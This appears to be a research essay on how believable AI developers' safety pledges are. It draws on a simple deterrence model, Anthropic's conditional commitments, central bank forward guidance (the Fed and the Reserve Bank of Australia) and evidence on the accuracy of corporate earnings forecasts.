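Suppose the developer whose rival has just launched would gain 40 by breaking its pledge and releasing early, but would lose 100 if the breach were detected. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected loss is only 30, so the developer breaks the pledge. At 0.5, the expected loss is 50, so it keeps the pledge. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 0.4. But if the gain is 120, the developer breaks the pledge even when detection is certain, because it loses only 100.

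Outsiders rarely know g, so they can use the condition only to estimate how likely the pledge is to survive. Suppose L is still 100 and they think g is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. They should then give the pledge a 15% chance of surviving when p is 0.3, a 25% chance when p is 0.5, and only a 50% chance even if detection were perfect.

False accusations weaken a pledge too. If a developer that keeps its word still has a probability q of being found in breach, the condition becomes g ≤ (p − q) × L. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.15, the pledge that held before now fails, since 0.35 × 100 is less than 40. A vague pledge can therefore fail even when critics watch closely, because a developer that expects them to accuse it either way has less reason to keep its word.

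Having an outside resolver settle an indicator raises p, and clear criteria should also keep q low. A promise not to release a model until a certain date needs little extra checking, because everyone can see a release. The resolver is most useful for conditions that are much harder to see, such as whether the company finished its tests or secured its model weights before release, but only if it has access to the evidence.

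The indicator raises L only if someone responds to a ruling that the developer missed its target in a way that hurts the developer. For example, customers may leave, investors may sell, or a regulator may step in. A clear ruling may make it easier for them to act, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. How much companies lose in this way is an empirical question.

A developer could also raise L by depositing money with a third party and agreeing to forfeit it if the resolver found a breach. A deposit of 50 would raise L from 100 to 150, and a gain of 120 would then no longer be worth taking if p was at least 0.8. Patell and Guest consider similar escrow arrangements for states but doubt that the sums could be large enough, because the gains from overwhelming power might be enormous. They also warn that a state with such power might stop caring about its reputation.

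AI developers face a milder version of this problem. As models become more valuable, g rises. If one developer is far ahead, its customers have no comparable alternative, so L may fall too. The condition is then hardest to meet for the most capable models, where a broken pledge could do the most harm.

A developer can more easily hold back a model when no rival offers anything similar. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, from general release because of its hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected partners. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to let defenders get ahead before similar abilities spread to less responsible actors. The decision suggests that Anthropic will give up some sales for safety, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a competitor were already selling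 an equivalent model to the customers it turned away.

### When safety depends on rivals

Some people object that a developer should not make unilateral promises, even ones it could keep. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) likewise says that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices on their own.

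One reply is a competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only if rivals are in a certain position or behave in a certain way. An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains three. The first two state the conditions for a delay that remained after version 3.0, and they cover only models above the policy's new threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
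- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two promises are easier to believe than an unconditional one because they apply when g is relatively small. A company with a long lead loses fewer customers by waiting, and a company whose rivals are all careful only has to be as careful as they are. But neither promise applies when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. That may well be the most dangerous situation, and Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause in that case.

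The conditions are also hard for outsiders to check. The first promise ends when Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, and the company says it will often have to use its best judgment. An indicator could replace the belief with a measurement. For example, the delay could last until a named testing organization finds that another developer's model scores within five points of Anthropic's on a chosen test. This indicator would miss models that rivals keep secret, but it would prevent a developer from ending its obligation by changing its mind.

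Conditional promises can also fail when several companies make them, because two developers who each promise to wait if the other does can both keep their word without waiting. They could avoid this by agreeing to start waiting on a fixed date, provided a resolver has confirmed that both have signed.

### Escape clauses

A rigid promise can also do harm when the facts change. Suppose a developer has promised three months of testing before release and then discovers that its new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. Keeping the model from the people who could fix those flaws might be worse than breaking the promise.

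The usual answer is an escape clause, which states in advance when the developer may depart from its promise. Kydland and Prescott wanted policy rules to be simple so that any departure would be obvious. They also wanted the rules to be hard to change "in all but emergency situations", and suggested that Congress could write monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years.

An escape clause makes a promise less credible because a developer can claim an emergency that doesn't exist. In the earlier case, g is 40, L is 100 and p is 0.5. If the developer could pass off half of its detected breaches as emergencies, the chance of incurring the loss after a breach would fall to 0.25. The expected loss would then be 25, which is less than g, so the pledge would no longer be credible. If an outside resolver decided what counted as an emergency and the developer could fool it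 only one time in ten, the expected loss would be 45 and the pledge would still be credible.

Another option is to charge for using the clause. If each use cost the developer 45, it would not invent an emergency to gain 40, and nobody would have to judge whether an emergency was real. But an honest developer would also have to pay, and a developer with 120 to gain would still use the clause.

The power to rewrite a policy is the widest escape clause. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, but Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Advance notice of, say, 60 days would at least give customers and regulators time to respond before a pledge disappeared. A two-year wait would be too long for AI, where a policy can be out of date within months.

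## What have central banks learned from forecasts and promises about interest rates?

A central bank, like an AI developer, can go back on what it tells the public. It sets a short-term interest rate at regular meetings, and nothing prevents it from choosing a rate next year that it ruled out this year. Even so, central banks often say what rates they expect to set, a practice economists call forward guidance. Investors trade on these statements immediately, so economists can use market prices to see how much investors believed them.

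### Why promise low rates for too long?

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), mainly controls the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Households and companies borrow for much longer, through mortgages and bonds. The rates they pay depend partly on what investors expect the overnight rate to be in later years. The Fed can therefore make borrowing cheaper today by persuading investors that the overnight rate will stay low.

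In an ordinary recession the Fed can cut the overnight rate, but not far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, the Fed cut its target to between 0% and 0.25%. That left little room for further cuts, but the Fed could still talk about future rates.

Suppose investors expect the overnight rate to be zero for two years and 3% in the third. A three-year loan should then cost about 1% a year, ignoring any charge for risk. If the Fed convinces investors that the rate will stay at zero in the third year too, the cost falls to about zero. If the Fed only confirms that the rate will be zero for two years, the cost stays at about 1%, because investors already expected that. To lower the cost, the Fed has to promise a lower rate for the third year than the economy will need by then.

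By the third year, companies will already have borrowed and spent, and keeping the rate at zero will mostly risk inflation. The Fed will then want to break its promise, which is the problem of time inconsistency again. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) compares the Fed to Odysseus, who had himself bound to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would tempt him to leave his ship. The Fed has no way to bind itself, so it has to rely on its reputation for keeping its word.

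### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Once the rate was near zero, the Fed's statements grew more specific. In December 2008 the Fed expected very low rates "for some time", and in March 2009 for "an extended period". In August 2011 it gave a date of mid-2013, which it moved to late 2014 in January 2012.

Readers could take "late 2014" in two ways. The Fed might have been predicting that the economy would stay weak until then, so that its usual policy would keep rates low, or promising to keep rates low until then even if the economy recovered sooner. Campbell and colleagues called the prediction Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi, and the promise Odyssean guidance.

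Delphic guidance forecasts the economy and the central bank's own likely or intended actions, without committing the bank to act. Odyssean guidance publicly commits the bank to a future action. A Delphic statement can be as exact as "There is a 90% chance that the rate will be below 0.5% on December 31, 2014." Campbell and colleagues don't use "Delphic" to mean ambiguous, although the oracle at Delphi was famous for ambiguous answers.

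The difference is easier to see in an equation. Economists often summarize a central bank's normal behavior as a rule, and the rate it actually sets is then

rate = rule + deviation.

In the version Campbell and colleagues estimated, the rule depends on inflation, how far unemployment is from its normal level, and recent interest rates. Suppose the economy has recovered by early 2014 and the rule gives 1.5%. If the Fed's earlier guidance was Delphic, the Fed can set the rate at 1.5% and explain that the economy did better than it forecast. If the guidance was Odyssean, the Fed committed to setting the rate 1.5 points below the rule and has to keep it at zero.

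The public can know about a deviation in advance without anyone having promised it. Campbell and colleagues split each quarter's deviation into a part that surprised investors in that quarter and parts that they had learned about up to a year earlier:

deviation in quarter t = ν(t, 0) + ν(t−1, 1) + ν(t−2, 2) + ν(t−3, 3) + ν(t−4, 4).

The first term in each bracket is the quarter in which investors learned of that part, and the second is how many quarters later it took effect. Between 1996 and mid-2007, investors knew about more than 80% of the variation in these deviations at least a quarter ahead. This suggests that the Fed communicated its plans well, but it doesn't show that the Fed was committed to them. In a comment on the paper, the economist Michael Woodford also warned that the result depends on having the right rule. If investors had a more complicated rule in mind, ordinary news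 about the economy would look like a deviation that the Fed had signaled.

### What forecasters heard

To find out which kind of guidance the public heard, Campbell and colleagues first measured how much each Fed statement surprised investors. They compared the prices of futures contracts before and after each statement, since those prices reflect the interest rates that investors expect. They then separated surprises about the current rate from surprises about its future path. Between 1994 and mid-2007, path surprises explained 90% of the movement in the rate expected a year ahead.

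Changing a few words could shift investors' expectations. In January 2004 the Fed left its rate unchanged but replaced a phrase about keeping rates low for "a considerable period" with one about being "patient" in raising them. Investors concluded that increases would come sooner.

The researchers then looked at monthly unemployment forecasts from about 50 private forecasters. A forecaster who hears that rates will be higher should expect unemployment to rise if they think the Fed has simply become tougher on inflation, because higher rates slow the economy. But they should expect it to fall if they think the Fed has seen signs that the economy is strong.

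When a statement raised the interest rate expected a year ahead by one percentage point, the forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts for each of the next three quarters by 0.16 to 0.19 percentage points on average. They seem to have treated the surprise as news about the economy, and so to have read at least some of the guidance as Delphic.

This evidence is fairly weak. The Fed's statements explained only a few percent of the changes in the forecasts, which also reflected a month of other news, and the Fed made too few statements after 2007 to support a firm conclusion. Charles Calomiris, another economist who commented on the paper, thought investors might instead have learned about the Fed's aims from its guidance, such as how much inflation it would accept to reduce unemployment. He also denied that the Fed had committed itself to anything. It had written that it "anticipates"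 low rates, and nobody can hold a central bank to an unclear promise.

The difference between a forecast and a promise matters to a central bank that wants people to borrow and spend. If people hear "low rates until late 2014" as a forecast that the economy will be weak until then, they may spend less.

Campbell, Fisher and colleagues followed up in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (2016), using direct measures of what the Fed knew and the public didn't. They found that Delphic guidance could fully explain the forecasters' puzzling reactions. But much of the movement in futures prices remained unexplained, so markets may also have responded to some Odyssean guidance. They also simulated the years from 2009 to 2014 with the Fed following its old rule as closely as it could. The economy would have done better under the rule in the first years after the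 crisis. But from late 2011, once the Fed had begun naming dates, its Odyssean guidance appears to have helped the economy.

### The 7/3 rule

Guidance is date-based if it names a date and state-based if it names a condition. In 2011 Charles Evans, a co-author of the 2012 paper and then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, proposed a state-based promise. The Fed would keep its rate near zero until either unemployment fell below 7% or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3%. The unemployment threshold would keep rates low even after a recovery had begun. The inflation threshold would protect the public from high inflation if the policy stimulated the economy too much.

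Campbell and colleagues used a model of the US economy to forecast what would happen if the Fed kept its rate near zero as announced. They then checked when the Fed would have had to stop under the 7/3 rule.

| Scenario | Result in the model | What the 7/3 rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| The economy develops as expected | It crosses neither threshold by the end of 2014 | Keep the rate near zero for longer than announced |
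| Households and companies finish paying down their debts early | Unemployment falls below 7% in the third quarter of 2012 | Start raising the rate in late 2012 |
| Long-run inflation expectations jump by one point | The economy crosses neither threshold by the end of 2014 | Keep the rate near zero |

A Fed that stuck to its date would have acted the same way in all three scenarios, while the rule would have responded to an early recovery about two years sooner. But the simulations assume that the public believes the Fed, so they can't show that a threshold would make it more believable. Calomiris opposed further stimulus but accepted that the 7/3 rule would be a real commitment, since anyone could check it against unemployment and inflation.

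In December 2012 the Fed adopted a similar policy, with thresholds of 6.5% for unemployment and 2.5% for projected inflation. Unemployment fell below 6.5% in 2014, but the Fed didn't raise its rate. Instead it removed the unemployment threshold from its guidance, which many people saw as a departure from what it had told them. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019), in *Can more public information raise uncertainty?*, point out that the Fed had kept to its literal wording. It had said that low rates were appropriate "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above 6.5%, but not that it would raise them right afterwards. Evans's proposal, by contrast, made the threshold a trigger for raising the rate.

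### Which wording changes expectations?

Ehrmann and his co-authors compared different kinds of guidance from six central banks, including the Fed, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of Japan. They looked at periods up to 2016 when interest rates were at or below 1%.

They measured the effect of guidance in two ways. One was how much professional forecasters disagreed about future interest rates, which should shrink if the guidance is useful to them. The other was how much the yield on two-year government bonds moved when economic news, such as a jobs report, differed from what investors had expected. If investors are sure that the central bank won't change its rate for two years, an unexpectedly good jobs report should barely move the yield.

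The table compares the results with periods without guidance. The results come from *How to signal the future path of interest rates?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019), the researchers' plain-language summary.

| Type of guidance | Example | Disagreement among forecasters | Reaction of bond yields to news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | ECB, 2013: rates will stay low for "an extended period of time" | No noticeable change | No noticeable change |
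| State-based | Fed, 2012: rates will stay low at least while unemployment is above 6.5% | Roughly halved | Weaker |
| Date-based, more than 18 months ahead | Fed, January 2012: rates will probably stay low until late 2014 | Nearly gone | Nearly gone |
| Date-based, up to 18 months ahead | Bank of Canada, April 2009: the rate will stay the same until mid-2010 if inflation allows | Slightly higher, if anything | Stronger |

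The full paper reports smaller effects on disagreement, which fell by about a third with state-based guidance and by about half with long-dated guidance. One likely reason is that the paper used forecasts of interest rates three months ahead, while the summary used forecasts a year ahead. Long-dated guidance had the largest effect on disagreement in both.

Surprisingly, announcing a date could make investors more sensitive to news. The researchers attribute this to what investors learn from market prices. Suppose one investor hears from a trucking company that orders are picking up, while another knows several employers who plan layoffs. Each trades on what they know, so the bond price combines their information, and everyone else can learn from the price.

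When a central bank gives guidance about interest rates, investors have less reason to rely on their own information. This is sensible for each of them, but market prices then reflect less of what they collectively know. The loss hardly matters if the guidance is strong, because investors already know where the rate is going. But if the guidance is weak, they may lose more information from prices than they gain from the guidance. They are then less certain about the rate than they were without guidance, and react more to public news such as the jobs report.

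The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Almost all the long-dated guidance came from the Fed, so the strong effect could be due to something about the Fed rather than the long dates. *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"* (Campbell, 2019) also urges caution about the result for short-dated guidance. And short-dated guidance no longer made yields more sensitive to news when the central bank was also buying bonds.

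The full paper also cites a survey of central bank governors and academic economists. More than 70% of the governors and more than 85% of the academics wanted to keep forward guidance as a tool. Both groups liked date-based guidance least. The academics clearly preferred state-based guidance, but the governors preferred open-ended guidance, which had no noticeable effect in the data. Governors may like it partly because it is unlikely to turn out obviously wrong.

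### How "2024" became a promise in Australia

A central bank's guidance can anchor expectations to an interest rate that turns out to be wrong. Forecasters who all trust the bank will agree with each other, but the bank can misjudge the economy as badly as anyone else.

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) described how this happened to it in *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* (2022). In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the bank cut its main interest rate to 0.25%. It announced it would not raise the rate until Australia was making progress towards full employment and the bank was confident that inflation would stay within its 2% to 3% target range. It also set a target for the yield on three-year government bonds, to keep longer-term borrowing cheap.

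In November 2020 the bank added that it did not expect to raise its rate for at least three years. By February 2021 its statement contained both a promise and a forecast, which Campbell and colleagues call Odyssean and Delphic guidance respectively. The bank promised not to raise the rate until inflation was "sustainably" within the target range, and it forecast that this would not happen "until 2024 at the earliest".

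Most people remembered the date, and the bank's attempts to qualify it made little difference. The day after the February statement, a journalist asked the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, whether a pledge of three to four years was too good to be true. Lowe answered, "I haven't pledged anything". In May, his deputy said the bank's decision would depend on the state of the economy, "not the calendar".

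The bank kept repeating the date partly because its bond target applied to a bond that matured in April 2024. If it had announced that rates might rise earlier, investors would have doubted the target. The board considered explaining the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would "muddy" the message and make it less effective. The bank also never told the public what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected.

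The economy did recover faster, and inflation was higher than forecast. In November 2021 the bank dropped its bond target and stopped giving 2024 in its regular statements as the expected date of a rate increase, though it still considered 2024 the most likely year. It raised its rate by a quarter of a point on May 3, 2022.

By then the bank judged that the economy had met its condition. If that judgment was right, the bank had kept its promise even though its forecast was wrong. Many Australians still thought it had broken a promise, and the RBA reports "considerable reputational damage". Investors were less easily misled because they had increasingly doubted the 2024 date.

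Lowe's comments about wages caused a similar misunderstanding. In March 2021 he said that wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year for inflation to stay within the target range. Some commentators took this to mean that the bank had a wage target.

The guidance probably did some good. On the day in March 2020 when the bank announced its package of measures, the three-year bond yield fell by 0.24 percentage points to 0.34%, though nobody can tell how much of that came from the guidance. The bank has not ruled out strong guidance in another emergency, but it would prefer to base it on a simple condition and would be cautious about giving dates. It also thinks it should have left out the word "sustainably" and promised not to raise the rate until inflation was between 2% and 3%. Outsiders could have checked that promise against published figures, without relying on the bank to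 decide what was sustainable.

### Why the Fed stopped giving guidance in 2026

Before becoming chair of the Fed in May 2026, Kevin Warsh told the Senate that he did not believe in forward guidance. At his first meeting as chair, in June, the Fed removed the guidance from its statement. Warsh also declined to contribute to the "dot plot", a quarterly chart of the rates that individual Fed officials expect (Saphir 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*).

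Warsh thinks that guidance makes a central bank slow to respond when the economy surprises it. Brookings' *What is a ‘reaction function’ in central banking?* gives the pandemic as an example. The Fed had indicated that it would keep its rate near zero until inflation was firmly back at 2% and employment was at its maximum. The economist Christina Romer argues that this guidance was one reason the Fed kept stimulating the economy for so long after inflation began to rise. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, said in July 2026 that her one regret was having "felt bound and compelled by forward guidance".

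Tying interest-rate guidance to economic conditions instead of a date does not always make it flexible enough, as the Fed's pandemic guidance showed. A central bank can choose a condition that turns out to be wrong, and keeping its promise may then do more damage than breaking it.

Warsh also argues that the Fed should learn about the economy from market prices, and that it can't if investors merely repeat what it has told them. Ehrmann and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism, in which guidance leads investors to put less of their own knowledge into prices. But in their model strong guidance still leaves investors less uncertain overall, so the model gives more reason to avoid weak guidance than to give none.

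Jan Hatzius, an economist at Goldman Sachs, disagrees with Warsh. He argues that investors in short-term interest rates bet on what the Fed will do, not on what it should do (Pringle 2026, *Kevin Warsh told Wall Street he'd be sharing less*). If the Fed explains less, they still have to guess its next move, but with less information. The Fed then learns even less about the economy from their bets.

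Silence may also make borrowing more expensive, because investors want to be paid for uncertainty. One market analyst told Rugaber (*Warsh's gamble*, 2026) that mortgage rates might be about a quarter of a point higher, which he considered a modest effect. The Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach* describes a poll that asked finance experts whether much less guidance and communication from the Fed would measurably improve financial markets over Warsh's four-year term. Weighted by the experts' confidence, 12% agreed, 31% were uncertain and 56% disagreed.

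Many of Warsh's critics accept that the Fed can do without forward guidance, but they want it to explain its reaction function, which is how it changes policy in response to the economy. "We expect to raise the rate in December" is forward guidance. To explain its reaction function, the Fed might instead say, "If inflation is still high in the fall and wages are rising faster, we will probably raise the rate. If only oil prices have gone up, we probably won't."

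Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, argued in the Clark Center poll that Warsh needs to explain the Fed's reaction function, or how it makes decisions, if he wants to learn from markets. If bond yields rise after a jobs report, investors may think that the economy is stronger or that the Fed cares more about jobs than they had assumed. The Fed can tell these explanations apart only if investors already know its reaction function. In practice, though, explaining the reaction function can also give guidance about future rates, because an investor who knows exactly how the Fed will respond to inflation, and who has a good inflation forecast, can work out the next decision.

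Warsh has replied that markets understand the Fed well enough. In July he pointed out that volatility, bond yields and inflation expectations had all fallen. On October 28, when the Fed held its rate at 3.75% to 4%, he acknowledged "bouts of volatility" in financial markets but said they had not surprised the committee (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

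Individual Fed officials still give their own guidance, even though official guidance has ended. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) reported in November that Christopher Waller, a member of the Fed's board, publicly supported a possible rate increase in December. In *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, Sahm (2026) advised readers to follow John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, to learn what the committee thinks. Hatzius had warned in August that the officials who speak loudest and most often would fill the gap, whether or not they represented the committee. It is too early to tell whether the Fed makes better decisions without guidance.

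### What carries over to AI developers

The Australian case suggests that AI developers should clearly separate their forecasts from their promises. Suppose a developer writes, "We will not release our next model until an outside team has tried and failed to steal its weights. We expect to pass this test by June 2028." The first sentence is a promise and the second is a forecast. If the developer delays the release until it passes in 2029, it has kept its promise, but many people will remember only that it missed June 2028.

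Labelling statements as promises or forecasts would help, especially if a resolver judged the two separately. Labels may not be enough, since many people still believed Lowe had made a pledge even though he denied it more than a year before the rate increase. A developer could also give several dates with probabilities, such as a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2029. Readers would then have less reason to focus on a single year.

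If dates draw attention away from conditions, that is a problem for forward indicators, which need a date. A developer can avoid it by setting a date for the judgment rather than for the release. For example, a resolver could report on January 31, 2029 whether the developer had released any model during 2028 that had not passed the test. This gives the indicator a deadline without implying that a release is due by any particular day.

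Developers should also expect people to treat promises as evidence of what the developer knows. Forecasters took a signal of higher interest rates as a sign that the economy was strong. Similarly, customers may take a strict new safeguard as a sign that the developer has found something dangerous in its models. They may be right, but a developer that worries about this reaction could be reluctant to promise the safeguard. Publishing the test results along with the promise would leave less to guesswork.

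Other parts of the central banks' experience do not apply to AI developers, because no market price tracks belief in a safety pledge. The Fed could see from futures prices within a day how investors had understood its statement, and it could correct any misunderstanding at its next meeting. A developer's share price, if it has one, depends on profits and much else. Surveys and forecasting platforms could provide some of the missing information, but more slowly and usually with little money at stake. A developer might learn only after missing a date that people had mistaken its forecast for a promise.

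Outsiders would also find it harder to check a developer's account of how it makes decisions. Campbell and colleagues could estimate the Fed's rule because they had more than eleven years of interest rate decisions to compare with inflation and unemployment. A developer makes far fewer major release decisions, and outsiders often can't see the test results behind them.

The most important difference is in what each institution controls. A central bank sets its own interest rate, so it can keep a promise to hold the rate at zero even if it comes to regret it. A developer can decide whether to release a model, but not when a safety problem will be solved. If it promises to have a reliable way of detecting deception in its models by 2028, it may work hard and still fail. Such a promise is in effect a forecast, and some of Anthropic's dated goals have the same problem. A developer can make a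 believable Odyssean promise only about its own actions, such as not releasing the model until the problem is solved.

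## How accurate are managers' earnings forecasts, and when are they believed?

Managers of listed companies publish many forecasts of their companies' profits or sales, known as earnings guidance. In June, for example, a company might announce that it expects to earn between $1.90 and $2.10 per share in the year to December. Soon after the year ends, it publishes its actual earnings, which outside auditors check, and anyone can compare them with the forecast.

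An AI developer that forecasts when its safeguards will be ready is in a similar position to a manager who forecasts earnings. Both know more than outsiders and have reasons to bias what they publish. A manager may forecast high profits to discourage shareholders from looking for a new manager, or low profits so that the company can beat the forecast. An earnings forecast also has most of the parts of a forward indicator: a quantity, a number to reach, a date, and audited accounts that leave little for a resolver to decide. Investors react to these forecasts within days, so researchers can use share prices to measure how much investors believed them.

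*Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission kept forecasts out of official filings until 1973 because it doubted that investors could keep managers honest. The evidence since then tests forward indicators under favorable conditions, because an audited figure soon shows whether a forecast was accurate. If managers mislead investors even under these conditions, outsiders should expect no better from AI developers, whose claims are harder to check.

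### How large is the bias?

Researchers often measure the error in a forecast of earnings per share as a fraction of the share price:

error = (forecast earnings − reported earnings) / share price.

Rogers and Stocken measured the errors in 955 earnings forecasts that 600 US companies made between 1996 and 2000. They used each company's first forecast of its earnings for the year, which came an average of 191 days before the year ended. Managers who forecast more than analysts expected were too optimistic by an average of 1.5% of the share price, and those who forecast less were too optimistic by an average of 1.8%.

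For a $40 share, an error of 1.5% of the share price is 60 cents, so a company that forecast earnings of $2.50 per share would report $1.90. That is a large miss, though a few very bad years can raise an average like this one.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether managers' forecasts were biased. Forecasts from the late 1960s and early 1970s seemed too optimistic, while several later samples showed no bias on average. But managers in different positions are biased in opposite directions, which can cancel out in an average. Rogers and Stocken combined five signs that a company's earnings were hard to predict, such as disagreement among analysts, into one measure. Where earnings were hard to predict, companies in financial trouble made more optimistic forecasts than healthy companies did. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms made more pessimistic forecasts than others, perhaps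 to make their markets look less attractive to newcomers.

A manager who forecasts far too high will stand out if the company's earnings are usually steady, but can blame the miss on bad luck if they swing widely. In the version of the study published in 2005, Rogers and Stocken also looked at lawsuits and insider trading, and again found that managers' willingness to mislead depends on how easily investors can detect it. This fits the condition for keeping a pledge, g ≤ p × L, since the chance of detection, p, is lower when a miss proves little. But some of these errors may have been honest, because the manager of a struggling company in an unpredictable business might sincerely expect a recovery that never comes.

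Managers were also more optimistic the further ahead they forecast. A company that forecasts in November already has ten months of results, so it has much less to guess. Outsiders should probably trust a developer's date more when it is two months away than when it is two years away.

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of annual earnings with those of outside analysts. Analysts were more accurate when a company's profits rose and fell with the wider economy, for instance with GDP or energy costs, while managers were more accurate when profits depended on their own actions. An AI developer probably has the same advantage over outsiders when it forecasts whether it will finish a security upgrade by March, but it may have little or none when it forecasts how fast the whole field will advance.

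### Ranges that are too narrow

Managers can be honest and still be too sure of their forecasts. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) surveyed finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of US companies, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011 and asked them to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. Each executive gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The return should have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

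The executives' ranges were too narrow. They were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, whereas the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. The return was below their range in 30.5% of cases and above it in 33.2%, so the executives were not simply too hopeful.

These forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all covered the same ten or so years of stock market history, which included two crashes. But even for forecasts made between mid-2003 and late 2006, when the market was calm, the return was inside the range only 59.1% of the time. A separate study of Japanese chief executives also found 36.3%. Ben-David and colleagues checked whether the executives they surveyed were just bad with numbers by asking them how many years it would take for $1 to become $1 million if it doubled every year. Those who were further from the right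 answer, 20, did not give narrower ranges.

The finance chiefs surveyed about the stock market had no inside knowledge of it, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they might be better at forecasting their own companies' affairs. But those who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about the returns on their own companies' projects.

If a developer rated twenty indicators 80% likely and was as overconfident as these finance chiefs, only about seven would come true, instead of the sixteen its ratings imply. It would probably do better on projects it runs itself, but readers should wait for some results before trusting its percentages.

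### Does compulsory forecasting cure optimism?

American managers can choose whether to forecast. Fewer than half of listed US companies publish numerical forecasts of sales and profits, according to *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020). Studies of US guidance therefore leave out the managers who chose not to forecast. In Japan, stock exchanges effectively require listed companies to forecast both sales and profits, although managers have considerable freedom over the numbers.

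Japanese managers therefore build up a public forecasting record whether they want one or not. Kato, Skinner and Kunimura (2009), in *Management Forecasts in Japan*, found that managers' first forecasts for the year are systematically too high. Managers lower these forecasts as the year goes on, so most companies' earnings end up matching or exceeding expectations. The forecasts were more optimistic at smaller companies, companies that were doing badly, and companies where insiders owned more of the shares. Companies that had been too optimistic before also tended to be so again. Kato and colleagues conclude that concern for reputation is not enough to make managers' forecasts accurate.

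Investors cannot see whether managers believe their own forecasts. Charoenwong and colleagues could judge this much better because they had two forecasts of the same figure from the same company, one for investors and one for the government. Japan's finance ministry surveys companies about the figures they forecast publicly, at roughly the same time. The answers are confidential, and no government agency may use them to take legal action against a company.

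The public and confidential forecasts were both too high on average, but the public ones were lower. The gap was about a tenth as wide as the range containing the middle half of forecast errors for profits, and as wide as that whole range for sales. Managers seem to have been sincerely too optimistic, but to have lowered their public forecasts to give themselves an easier target. Those who received more of their pay as bonuses lowered their forecasts more. Executives' pay tended to rise the year after their company had been pessimistic in public.

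Companies that named finance as their most pressing problem were instead more optimistic in public than in private, particularly if they raised money mainly by issuing shares. This was presumably because a higher share price would help them raise money.

Having outsiders settle the forecasts might discourage a developer from publishing ones it doesn't believe, but it can't make the developer less optimistic. Compulsory indicators would at least stop the least reliable developers from avoiding a track record.

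Kitagawa (2021), in *Macroeconomic uncertainty and management forecast accuracy*, reports that Japanese managers are less optimistic when the economy is uncertain. This seems to conflict with the American finding that bias grows when earnings are hard to predict. One possible explanation is that share prices fall further after a missed forecast in uncertain times, so managers have more reason to be careful.

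### What makes good news believable?

Investors have reason to doubt managers who forecast higher profits than analysts expect. In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003) examined the statements managers added to support their forecasts. They separated vague remarks, which they called "soft talk", from forward-looking statements that investors could later verify. "Customers love our new range" would be soft talk, whereas investors could check "We expect sales of $400 million" against the company's accounts.

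Managers used soft talk about as often with good news as with bad, but they were more likely to add verifiable statements to good news. Good-news forecasts moved share prices only when managers added such statements, while bad-news forecasts moved prices whether or not they did.

The 2003 study is the closest existing test of the proposal to attach forward indicators to safety pledges. A developer that promises to keep the risks of its next model under control is making a claim that suits it, like a manager who forecasts higher profits. Under the proposal, the developer would also make more specific claims that outsiders can check later. In the study, investors responded to forecasts of higher profits only when the company had added claims of this kind.

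Verifiable details could help in two ways. A manager who exaggerates future profits also has to exaggerate sales or understate costs, which gives investors more chances to catch the lie. The details also show how the manager arrived at the forecast. *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller 2009), a review by a co-author of the study, suggests that investors use these details both to understand a forecast and to judge its credibility.

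However, managers chose whether to add details, and those with good reasons for optimism may have had more details to give. Investors might then have responded to those reasons rather than to the chance of checking the details later. The study also measured what investors believed, which doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate.

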